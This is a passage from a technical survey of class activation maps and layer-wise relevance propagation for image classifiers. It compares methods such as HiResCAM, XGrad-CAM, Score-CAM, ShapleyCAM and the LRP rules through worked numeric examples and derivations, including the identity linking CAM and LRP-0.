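$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose values add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for every head with one dense layer. The class score of such a head is

$$S = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} v_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + b.$$

The derivative of the score $S$ with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $v_k(i,j)$, so HiResCAM's value at $(i,j)$ is $\sum_k v_k(i,j)A_k(i,j)$. This is the amount that location added to the score, and the map sums to $S - b$. A location with a positive value therefore raised the score. This guarantee applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to individual pixels. With global average pooling, $v_k(i,j)$ is $w_k/Z$ everywhere, and HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM.

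XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel but chooses it differently. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, start from two requirements. Sensitivity means that a channel's total in the heatmap should equal the fall in the class score when that channel is set to zero. Conservation means that the whole heatmap should add up to the class score. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the score can be written exactly as

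$$S = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the effect of the biases in the later layers. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, and ignoring the way that removing one channel changes the effect of the others, both requirements lead to an average of the gradients weighted by the activations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\,g_k(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)}.$$

Fu and colleagues measured the two omitted terms on 1,000 images with AlexNet, two VGG networks, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101. Both were small on average at the last layer with spatial positions. They were large in shallow layers, so XGrad-CAM is justified only near the end of the network.

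LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, weights each location separately, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. The table shows the results of the four formulas for the example, before any final ReLU.

| Method | Multiplier for each cell (top row; bottom row) | Map (top row; bottom row) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1; 1, 2 | 4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.75, 0.75; 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 1.5; 1.5, 3 | 6 |
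| HiResCAM | 0, 2; −1, 1 | 0, 4; −2, 4 | 6 |
| LayerCAM | 0, 2; 0, 1 | 0, 4; 0, 4 | 8 |

XGrad-CAM's heatmap has the correct total but the wrong value in the lower-left cell. With only one channel, the heatmap is identical to Grad-CAM's after rescaling, because the two methods can then differ only in the relative weights of the channels. LayerCAM leaves out the negative contribution, so its total is too high.

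LayerCAM is mainly used in earlier layers, where a channel's average gradient carries little information about any particular location. Eshghi and colleagues describe how it improves localisation by combining fine detail from shallow layers with class evidence from deep ones. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are based on a confusion of localisation with explanation. In one of Cai's examples, the photograph shows a cat and a dog, but the class to explain is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. A good heatmap for the orchid should avoid both animals, which is difficult for a method that discards negative gradients because strong activations can only add to its map.

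### How much HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ in practice

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without global average pooling, so that the methods would not coincide, and trained them further on 7,087 images. They measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations that the model had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, while Grad-CAM's mean distance for the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The zero follows from the proof, so it is not independent evidence for HiResCAM. The Grad-CAM figures show that averaging the gradients changes real heatmaps as well as those in contrived examples.

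Grad-CAM localised better than HiResCAM when both were compared with outlines drawn by people. With the ResNet variant, its mean IoU was 31.8 per cent, against 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. The scores were closer with the DenseNet variant, at 29.4 and 28.9 per cent. Each method used its best threshold for each class, so the difference isn't due to the choice of threshold.

Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlighted region, so they paid 42 crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM without knowing which method had produced which. Five workers judged each pair. Workers more often found Grad-CAM's highlight smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, bigger for 16, and more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, 71 per cent of answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14 per cent HiResCAM's. For potted plants, however, 68 per cent called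 HiResCAM's bigger, because the model had also relied on other parts of the image and Grad-CAM's heatmap sometimes hid this.

The enlargement makes sense given the formula, because Grad-CAM highlights a channel wherever it is active, even where the dense layer gave it little or negative weight. If the channel responds to dogs, those places are often part of the dog. The heatmap then outlines the dog better but explains the score less accurately, which is why Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of explanations. They would use it to judge the classifier instead. If a heatmap is known to be faithful but overlaps poorly with the object, the classifier is probably using the background, though coarse feature maps also lower the overlap.

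This kind of mistake could mislead a doctor. In two examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Several dense layers and vanishing gradients

HiResCAM's guarantee no longer holds when the network has a second dense layer. With ReLUs between the layers, the gradients depend on which neurons are active and describe only the effect of small changes to the current activations. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero passes no gradient back, even if the activation that made its input negative decided the outcome.

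Suppose a head receives one activation $a$ and computes

$$S = 1 - \max(0,\,1-a).$$

The score is 0 when $a = 0$ and 1 when $a = 2$, so the activation is responsible for the whole score. But at $a = 2$ a small change in $a$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, an effect researchers call saturation. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, LayerCAM and HiResCAM therefore all give the activation a value of zero, and the entire score is in the bias term $\varepsilon$ of Fu and colleagues' equation.

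*Integrated Grad-CAM* addresses it by adding up gradient-based terms along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 while $a$ rises from 0 to 1 and 0 from there to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $a$ gives the correct contribution, 1. The method requires computing a gradient at every step of the path, and the result depends on the baseline.

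A slight change in the input can also significantly change a gradient-based heatmap, as *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes. Smooth Grad-CAM++ therefore adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients, which requires a forward and a backward pass for each copy.

### Removing and masking channels

Ablation-CAM avoids gradients altogether. It sets one channel to zero, recalculates the class score, and uses the relative fall as the channel weight:

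$$\alpha_k = \frac{S - S_{\setminus k}}{S},$$

where $S_{\setminus k}$ is the score without channel $k$. In the saturated example, removing the activation lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the weight is 1. The calculation has to be repeated for each channel, of which there are usually hundreds, although in principle only the head needs to run again.

This formula does not reduce to CAM. With global average pooling, removing channel $k$ lowers the score by $w_kF_k$, so the weight contains the channel's mean activation as well as $w_k$. The heatmap then multiplies it by the activations again. For the two-channel example with $w = (3,-1)$, means of 1 and 2 and a score of 1, the ablation weights are 3 and −2. The map is

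$$3A_1 - 2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -4 \\ -4 & -8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which doubles the influence of the second channel compared with CAM, and its mean is −1 although the score is 1. Dividing the fall in score by the channel's total activation instead would give $w_k/Z$ and restore CAM's map. Fu and colleagues' sensitivity requirement amounts to the same correction.

Score-CAM keeps a channel and hides the rest of the picture. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it onto the image and runs the classifier on the result. If $s_k$ is the class score for the image masked with channel $k$, the weights are

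$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l)}.$$

Because the masking happens at the input, each channel requires a complete forward pass. According to Cai, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM typically need hundreds of times as much computation as a gradient method, which makes them impractical for large image collections. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a channel that counts against the class still adds a little to the map. The masked images are as unnatural as those used in the deletion and insertion measures.

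Eshghi and colleagues review several attempts to improve Score-CAM. Cluster-CAM groups similar channels to reduce the number of forward passes. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most important channels and runs the masking test only on those, which makes it about eight times faster on CLIP. ScoreCAM++ changes the rescaling, because stretching every feature map to the range 0 to 1 makes a barely active channel look as important as a very active one.

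Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score, so it needs no gradients or extra passes. It treats the activations at each location as a list of numbers, one per channel, and finds the combination of channels that varies most across the image (the first principal component). The coefficients of that combination are the channel weights. This works even if the dense layers have misclassified the image, but the heatmap is the same for every class. If a photograph contains one dominant object, the method may still locate it well. A related method, GFR-CAM, extracts a series of mathematically independent maps, so secondary objects can appear in the later ones.

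### Weights from contributions

Removing channels one at a time ignores how they work together. If either of two channels is enough to produce a high score, removing one changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by adding the channels one by one in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score. In this case, each of the two channels would get half the score. An exact calculation for $n$ channels needs the score for all $2^n$ combinations, which is infeasible for a network with hundreds of channels.

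LIFT-CAM approximates the Shapley values of the channels with a single backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. In the saturated example, with $a = 0$ as the reference, a change of 2 in the activation goes with a change of 1 in the score, so DeepLIFT assigns it a contribution of 1 where the gradient gave 0. For a head with one dense layer, a reference of zero leads to

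$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} v_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j).$$

This equals the fall in the score when the channel is removed, so in that case LIFT-CAM produces the same heatmap as Ablation-CAM with a fraction of the computation. Like Ablation-CAM, it tends to count strong channels twice. According to Eshghi and colleagues, LIFT-CAM beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on both deletion and insertion on samples of ImageNet. With deeper heads, the quality of its weights is limited by DeepLIFT's approximation and the choice of reference. Relevance-CAM takes its weights from LRP instead.

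ShapleyCAM treats each location as a player that contributes the activations of all channels at that point. Cai first shows that, under a linear approximation of the score around its current value, the Shapley value of a location is $\sum_k g_k(i,j)A_k(i,j)$, which is HiResCAM. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients in that expression with their spatial averages. Cai considers this an advantage when gradients are noisy, because the feature maps show the layout of the image more reliably.

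ShapleyCAM adds the next term of the approximation, which uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. Working out the average over all orders gives

$$\phi(i,j) = \sum_k A_k(i,j)\Big[g_k(i,j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(HA)_k(i,j)\Big].$$

If the score is the product of two activations that both equal 1, the gradient with respect to each is also 1. HiResCAM therefore assigns 1 to each location, for a total of 2, although the score is 1. The correction subtracts a half from each location's value, so the total equals the score.

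A head made of dense layers and ReLUs has no curvature except where a ReLU switches on or off, so the correction is normally zero for the raw class score and doesn't help in the saturated example. The second derivatives matter if one explains a curved function of the scores, such as the softmax probability. Cai proposes such a function, ReST, meant to avoid the drawbacks of both the class score and the probability. In tests with 12 networks and six measures on ImageNet, adding the Hessian usually improved the heatmaps.

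Contributions can also serve as channel weights in networks that have no classes. Some of these networks recognise a bird by measuring how similar the pooled features of its picture are to those of another picture. This similarity is a sum with one term per channel, and Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023) use those terms as channel weights in *Feature Activation Map*. Grad-CAM can also be applied to such networks, because it can start from any output with a gradient, including a similarity score. Their claim that earlier CAM methods cannot explain these networks, because all of them depend on a dense classifier, is therefore too strong.

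Channels often respond together, so their contributions can overlap. NObSP-CAM (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026, *NObSP*) uses a calibration set of 1,000 to 5,000 images to estimate the part of the predictions that each channel accounts for and the others don't. It does this with an oblique projection, which splits a quantity into components that are not at right angles to each other. The positive contributions become the channel weights, and a new image needs only a forward pass. Calibration took a median of 6.7 seconds for ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, and 25 minutes for MobileNetV2, which has 1,280.

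Caicedo and colleagues tested NObSP-CAM with a version of the deletion metric that measures how far the class probability falls when the highlighted patches are removed, so a higher score is better. Across four networks and three image datasets, Grad-CAM scored 0.614, Grad-CAM++ 0.604, NObSP-CAM 0.600 and Eigen-CAM 0.582. Eigen-CAM scored highest in one of the twelve combinations, ResNet-18 on the small single-object images of CIFAR-10. NObSP-CAM scored slightly below Grad-CAM even though it may have had an advantage, because the test images came from the same set as its calibration images. All four networks have global average pooling, so CAM could have read exact channel weights from the dense layer without calibration or a backward pass. NObSP-CAM would be more useful for heads with several dense layers, but these experiments did not include any.

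### Comparing a class with its nearest rival

All these methods explain why the score for one class is high. For two similar species of gull, much of the answer is the same: both have a beak, wings and white feathers. Finer-CAM, introduced in 2025, explains the difference between two class scores instead. If $c$ is the class of interest and $d$ a similar one, the target is $S_c - S_d$. Gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, so with Grad-CAM the channel weight becomes

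$$\alpha_k = \alpha_k^{(c)} - \alpha_k^{(d)}.$$

A channel for beaks that counts equally for both species drops out, while a channel for the colour of the legs may remain. The two classes in the earlier example have weights of $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and equal scores. Their difference gives weights of $(4,-2)$ and the map

$$4A_1 - 2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & -4 \\ -4 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its values add up to zero, as they should for equal scores, and they show which locations favour one class over the other.

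Finer-CAM can use different ways of calculating the weights. Eshghi and colleagues report that it improved the localisation scores of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM on the CUB bird photographs. It also helped on a collection of car models. The heatmap depends on the choice of rival class and works best when the two classes look alike. If the rival to a gull were "teapot", nearly everything about the gull would count as a difference, and the heatmap would again cover most of the bird.

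## How relevance passes through dense and convolutional layers

Channel weights produce a map of only the last convolutional layer. LRP continues back to the input pixels by dividing each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs.

### Dividing one neuron's relevance

Let neuron $k$ have inputs with activations $a_j$, weights $w_{jk}$ and a bias $b_k$. During classification it computes

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

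Input $j$ contributes $a_j w_{jk}$ to this total. Suppose that the neuron has already received relevance $R_k$ from the layer above and, for now, that it has no bias. The simplest division is in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}}\,R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

The fractions add up to 1, so neuron $k$ passes on exactly the relevance it received. An input usually feeds many neurons, and its relevance is the sum of the shares from all of them. The total relevance therefore stays the same from one layer to the next.

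If $R_k$ is positive, the inputs that activated the neuron get positive relevance. If the neuron counted against the class, $R_k$ is negative and the signs reverse, so those inputs count as evidence against the class.

### Five rules

The proportional division is LRP-0. The other rules change the fraction. Writing $x^+$ for $\max(0,x)$ and $x^-$ for $\min(0,x)$, and assuming that activations are never negative, the shares $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ are:

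$$\text{LRP-}\varepsilon:\quad \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

$$\text{LRP-}\gamma:\quad \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}\,R_k$$

$$\text{LRP-}\alpha\beta:\quad \left(\alpha\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}^+} - \beta\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}^-}\right)R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

$$z^+:\quad \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}^+}\,R_k$$

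In the two-channel example, the dense layer receives the channel means $F = (1, 2)$ and has weights $w = (3, -1)$. The contributions are 3 and −2, and the class score is 1.

| Rule | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-0 uses the contributions unmodified. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) attribute LRP-0's noisy heatmaps to small denominators. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, the denominator is 0.01 and the inputs receive relevances of 300 and −299. In a ReLU network, however, a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, so a neuron with an activation of 0.01 normally receives very little. Large relevances can still arise if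 the denominator leaves out the bias, as in their formula, because a strongly active neuron can then have a denominator near zero.

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, explains the noise better. LRP-0 closely follows the network's gradient, which is noisy in deep networks.

LRP-ε reduces all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, and the reduction is largest where the contributions nearly cancel. An ε of 1 absorbs half the relevance when the contributions are 3 and −2, but only an eleventh when they are 30 and −20. This makes the heatmap sparser and its total lower than the class score. In practice ε is usually much smaller. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation for a current software package, gives a default of one millionth.

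LRP-γ increases the positive weights before dividing. With γ = 1, the contributions become 6 and −2, so the new denominator is 4. Negative contributions still count, but less. As γ grows, their share shrinks toward zero and the rule approaches z+.

LRP-αβ divides $\alpha R_k$ among the positive contributions and $-\beta R_k$ among the negative ones, so the negative total depends on β and not on how strong the negative contributions were. If channel 2 had contributed −0.01 instead of −2, the score would have been 2.99, and with β = 1 the channel would have received −2.99. Bach and colleagues originally put a plus sign between the two terms and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the setting in the table appears in some papers as β = −1.

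*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for a wide range of networks because these values produce sharp heatmaps. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues found that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, but that α = 1 and β = 0 (the z+ rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

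The z+ rule discards negative contributions altogether. The channel that lowered the score from 3 to 1 gets nothing, and for a positive score no input can ever receive negative relevance. In return, the heatmap changes smoothly. The tutorial shows this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1+x_2).$$

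For inputs of 1.01 and 1, LRP-0 gives relevances of 1.01 and 0. If the inputs are swapped, it gives 0 and 1.01, although the output is the same. The z+ rule gives 0.51 and 0.50 in the first case and 0.50 and 0.51 in the second. However, it assigns almost half the relevance to the smaller input, even though a slight change to that input would not change the output.

Nyiri and Gibaru wanted a rule with no settings to choose. Their R-LRP replaces the denominator with the number of inputs, $n$, so the share becomes $a_j w_{jk} R_k / n$. This avoids dividing by small numbers, but a neuron with a total of 10 now passes on ten times as much per unit of relevance it receives as a neuron with the same number of inputs and a total of 1. Relevance is no longer conserved at each neuron, and the shares no longer show how much of the score each input accounts for.

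### The step through a convolution

A convolutional layer is a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Take a row of four cells with activations $(2, 1, 0, 3)$ and a filter with weights $(1, 2)$. Sliding the filter along the row is the same as multiplying by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

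Suppose the three output cells have relevances of 2, 1 and 3. The first output had contributions of 2 and 2, so it gives 1 to each of the first two input cells. The second had contributions of 1 and 0, so it gives all of its relevance to the second input cell. The third had contributions of 0 and 6, so it gives all 3 to the fourth. The input cells' relevances are then $(1, 2, 0, 3)$, which sum to 6, as the outputs' do.

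The second input cell collects relevance from two outputs because the filter used it twice. In two dimensions, with many channels, the cell at location $p$ of channel $j$ receives

$$R_j(p) = a_j(p)\sum_k\sum_q \frac{w_{jk}(p-q)}{z_k(q)}\,R_k(q),$$

where $q$ runs over all output cells whose filter window covers $p$. With three-by-three filters that move one cell at a time and 512 output channels, a cell away from the border collects $9 \times 512 = 4{,}608$ shares.

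The example also shows how LRP gains resolution. The third output covers two input cells, but its relevance goes only to the one that was active. Within each window, the activations and weights of the earlier layer determine where the relevance goes. Earlier layers also have finer grids, so as LRP goes back through the pooling layers, a 14 by 14 map becomes 28 by 28 and eventually has a value for every pixel. A class activation map of the last layer can only be enlarged by interpolating between its 196 cells.

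Software doesn't have to build the matrix. The 2017 tutorial breaks the calculation into four steps that use ordinary network operations:

1. Run the layer forward, with modified weights if the rule requires them, to get the denominators: 4, 1 and 6 in the example.
2. Divide each output's relevance by its denominator: 0.5, 1 and 0.5.
3. Send these ratios back through the layer as if they were gradients: 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 1.
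4. Multiply by the input activations: 1, 2, 0 and 3.

A complete heatmap takes about as much computation as one backward pass. According to Samek and colleagues, a graphics processor can produce hundreds per second.

### Pooling and ReLU

Average pooling is a linear layer whose weights are all $1/Z$, so the weights cancel and each cell gets relevance in proportion to its activation. Under LRP-0, channel 2 of the example has a relevance of −2 and activations of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so its cells receive 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. Channel 1 is active in only one cell, which receives the channel's full relevance of 3. LRP-γ and z+ divide a channel's relevance in the same way because there are no negative weights. LRP-αβ with α = 2 needs an exception because there are no negative contributions to receive the $-\beta R_k$, so the positive ones would get twice the channel's relevance.

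For max pooling, Bach and colleagues assign all the relevance to the largest activation in the window, since only that one reached the next layer. If two cells have activations of 5 and 4.9, a slight change to the image can move all the relevance from one cell to the other. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations avoids such jumps, but it gives nearly half to a cell whose activation didn't reach the next layer.

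Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no separate rule for the ReLU. Once a neuron's relevance is known, how it is divided depends only on the contributions to $z_k$, not on the activation function that follows. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and passes none on.

### What the bias absorbs

Neurons in real networks have biases, which belong to no pixel. If the denominator of LRP-0 includes the bias, the inputs together receive

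$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right).$$

With a bias of 1, the class score in the example would be 2. The inputs would still get 3 and −2, which sum to 1, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1. With a bias of −0.5, the score would be 0.5, and the inputs would still get a total of 1, twice the score. The pixel values in a real heatmap therefore seldom add up exactly to the class score.

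A bias can absorb all of the relevance. For the saturated head $S = 1 - \max(0,\,1-a)$ at $a = 2$, the hidden neuron outputs zero, so the only contribution to the score is the output neuron's bias of 1. LRP therefore assigns no relevance to $a$ and does no better than the gradient-based methods.

One remedy is to divide the bias's share among the inputs. Another is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as the tutorial's code for the z+ rule does. Relevance is then conserved exactly, but the inputs get credit for a constant that is the same for every image. Montavon and colleagues also advise training networks with zero or negative biases, though this does not help explain a network that is already trained.

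### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Many CNNs contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to make training easier. In a trained network it applies fixed numbers: it subtracts a mean $m$, divides by a standard deviation $s$, multiplies by $g$ and adds $t$. Because this is a linear operation, one can merge it with the neighbouring layer. If it follows a convolutional or dense layer and comes before the ReLU, the merged layer has

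$$w'_{jk} = \frac{g_k}{s_k}\,w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = t_k + \frac{g_k}{s_k}\,(b_k - m_k).$$

Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer leaves the network's outputs the same, and LRP can treat the two layers as one. All weights into neuron $k$ are multiplied by the same factor $g_k$, so the proportions between its inputs do not change. The bias changes and, if $g_k$ is negative, so does the sign of every contribution. Batch normalisation placed after the ReLU merges with the following layer instead. Each input channel then has its own factor, so the proportions change.

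Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging batch normalization layers with the earlier practice of skipping them. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they judged the merged heatmaps better for convolutional networks. For networks made only of dense layers, both approaches produced unusable heatmaps that highlighted the whole centre of the image. They compared the heatmaps only by eye, which is weak evidence that merging makes them more faithful, so the case for merging rests mainly on the algebra.

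Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add a block's input back to its output, $y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x$. This sum is a linear layer with two weights of 1, so LRP-0 can divide the relevance of $y$ in proportion to the two terms. If $x = 3$ and $\mathcal{F}(x) = 1$, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the direct connection and 1 for the convolutions, which pass it back to the block's input. The input's relevance is the sum of what arrives by both routes.

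Nyiri and Gibaru saw artefacts in their heatmaps when the relevances from the two routes differed in magnitude, and they rescaled each route to conserve its total relevance. Artefacts are harder to avoid where a block halves the grid. The direct connection there reads only one cell in four, so its relevance lands on isolated cells and leaves a regular pattern of dots.

### The last step to the pixels

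The z+ rule assumes that inputs are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but often not for pixels, since software usually shifts their values to lie around zero. A dark pixel can also be evidence: a filter with a negative weight at some position responds more strongly if the pixel there is dark. The z^B rule takes this into account by using the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

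$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-}{\sum_p \left(x_p w_{pk} - l_p w_{pk}^+ - h_p w_{pk}^-\right)}\,R_k.$$

For a positive weight, the numerator is $w_{ik}(x_i - l_i)$, the weight times the pixel's distance from the darkest value. For a negative weight, it is $|w_{ik}|(h_i - x_i)$, the weight's size times the pixel's distance from the brightest value. Neither can be negative. Suppose pixels range from −1 to 1, and a neuron with a relevance of 5 has weights of 2 and −1 on pixels with values of 0.5 and −1. The numerators are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, so the pixels receive relevances of 3 and 2. The z+ rule would have given all 5 to the first pixel. A pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of the relevances of its three colour channels.

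### Deep Taylor decomposition

A heatmap can conserve relevance and contain no negative values but still be uninformative. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two examples, one that spreads the score evenly over the image and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. They wanted to derive the propagation rules from a mathematical principle because researchers had until then chosen them largely by trial and error.

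A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root, its value is approximately the sum of each input's difference from the root times the gradient there. For a photograph of a building, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a root for a whole network is difficult, so deep Taylor decomposition looks for one at each neuron instead. It assumes that $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is a positive constant. While the neuron is active, its relevance is then a linear function of its inputs, and each input's share is

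$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j),$$

where $\tilde a_j$ is the input's value at the root.

In the two-channel example, $c_k$ is 1 and the roots are the points where $3F_1 - F_2 = 0$. Setting both inputs to zero gives relevances of $3 \cdot 1$ and $-1 \cdot 2$, as under LRP-0. Lowering only the positively weighted input until the score reaches zero gives the root $(2/3,\,2)$ and relevances of 1 and 0, as under the z+ rule. The root $(0.5,\,1.5)$ gives 1.5 and −0.5, as under LRP-γ. Each rule thus explains the difference between the actual activations and a particular alternative. A root closer to the actual activations preserves more of the image's context, which is one reason Samek and colleagues give for preferring other rules to LRP-0 in most of the network.

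However, the theory does not determine which root to use. The point $(2, 6)$ is also a root with no negative activations. Using it would give channel 1 a relevance of −3 and channel 2 a relevance of 4, even though channel 2 lowered the score. Choosing the nearest root would exclude this point, but LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ do not use the nearest root.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that the problem gets worse over several layers. If the roots stay fixed under small changes to the activations, the procedure reduces to multiplying the network's gradient by the difference between the input and its root, so it has the same noise it was meant to avoid. If the roots move with the activations, the result also depends on how they move, and because the theory places no limit on this, it can justify any heatmap.

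Defenders of the assumption that $c_k$ is constant argue that it depends only weakly on any single activation because it sums over many. Sixt and Landgraf also question this assumption. They reply that $c_k$ is constant only if the root and the actual activations lie in the same linear region, where the network's gradient does not change. They tested this on a small untrained network with three layers and 1,000 random inputs. All four rules they tried placed some roots outside the region, and some roots had the same network output as the original input, so they could not explain that output. A test on one small random network does not measure how often this happens in trained classifiers, but it is enough to refute a general guarantee. The rules still conserve relevance, but their derivation from Taylor expansions is not evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

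## Where class activation maps and relevance propagation coincide

CAM requires the last convolutional layer to be followed by global average pooling and one dense layer. Propagating relevance back through these two steps with LRP-0, the simplest LRP rule, gives the same heatmap as CAM at that convolutional layer.

### The central identity

The output neuron starts with the class score $S = \sum_k w_kF_k$ as its relevance, leaving out the bias for now. Channel $k$ contributed $w_kF_k$ to that score, so the dense layer gives it

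$$R_k = \frac{w_kF_k}{\sum_l w_lF_l}\,S = w_kF_k.$$

The pooling layer computed $F_k$ by adding up the terms $A_k(i,j)/Z$. LRP-0 divides $R_k$ among the cells in proportion to those terms, and the mean cancels:

$$R_k(i,j) = \frac{A_k(i,j)/Z}{F_k}\;w_kF_k = \frac{w_kA_k(i,j)}{Z}.$$

Adding up the channels gives

$$\sum_k R_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_kA_k(i,j) = \frac{M(i,j)}{Z}.$$

LRP-0, stopped at the last convolutional layer and summed over channels, is therefore CAM divided by the number of locations. A channel that is inactive everywhere makes the middle step 0/0, but it contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance. If $F_k$ is a sum instead of a mean, as Zhou and colleagues define it, the factor $1/Z$ disappears.

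For the two-channel example, adding the cell relevances already worked out for each channel gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is CAM's map divided by 4.

A bias $b$ in the dense layer has little effect on the heatmap. If the denominator includes the bias, $R_k$ is still $w_kF_k$ and the bias receives the remaining relevance. If the denominator leaves it out, every channel's relevance is multiplied by $S/(S-b)$. For example, if the channels contribute 3 and −2 and the bias is 1, the score $S$ is 2 and the channels get 6 and −4. The heatmap keeps its shape, but all its signs reverse in the unusual case where $S$ and $S-b$ have opposite signs.

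The closest published derivation is by Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*. They wanted to show that the backward pass of LRP-0 amounts to a second network that turns a class score into a map of the image. In their version of the steps above, each channel first receives a constant map with the value $w_k/Z$, and multiplying it by the activations gives $w_kA_k(i,j)/Z$. They then carry these terms into the next layer without summing them over the channels, which would give CAM divided by $Z$.

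*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the pooling step from deep Taylor decomposition. The objections to that theory do not affect this step, because the theory's assumption that $c_k$ is constant holds exactly in CAM's head. There, $R_k = F_kw_k$, so $c_k$ is the weight $w_k$, which is fixed after training.

Moving the dense layer before the pooling, as a convolution with one-by-one filters, gives a shorter derivation of the same map. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that the network still computes the same scores. LRP-0 then divides $S$ among the cells of $M$ in proportion to their values, which again gives $M(i,j)/Z$.

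### Other rules change the channel weights

Under any of the LRP rules, the dense layer determines a total $R_k$ for each channel, and pooling spreads it in proportion to activation. The map always has the form

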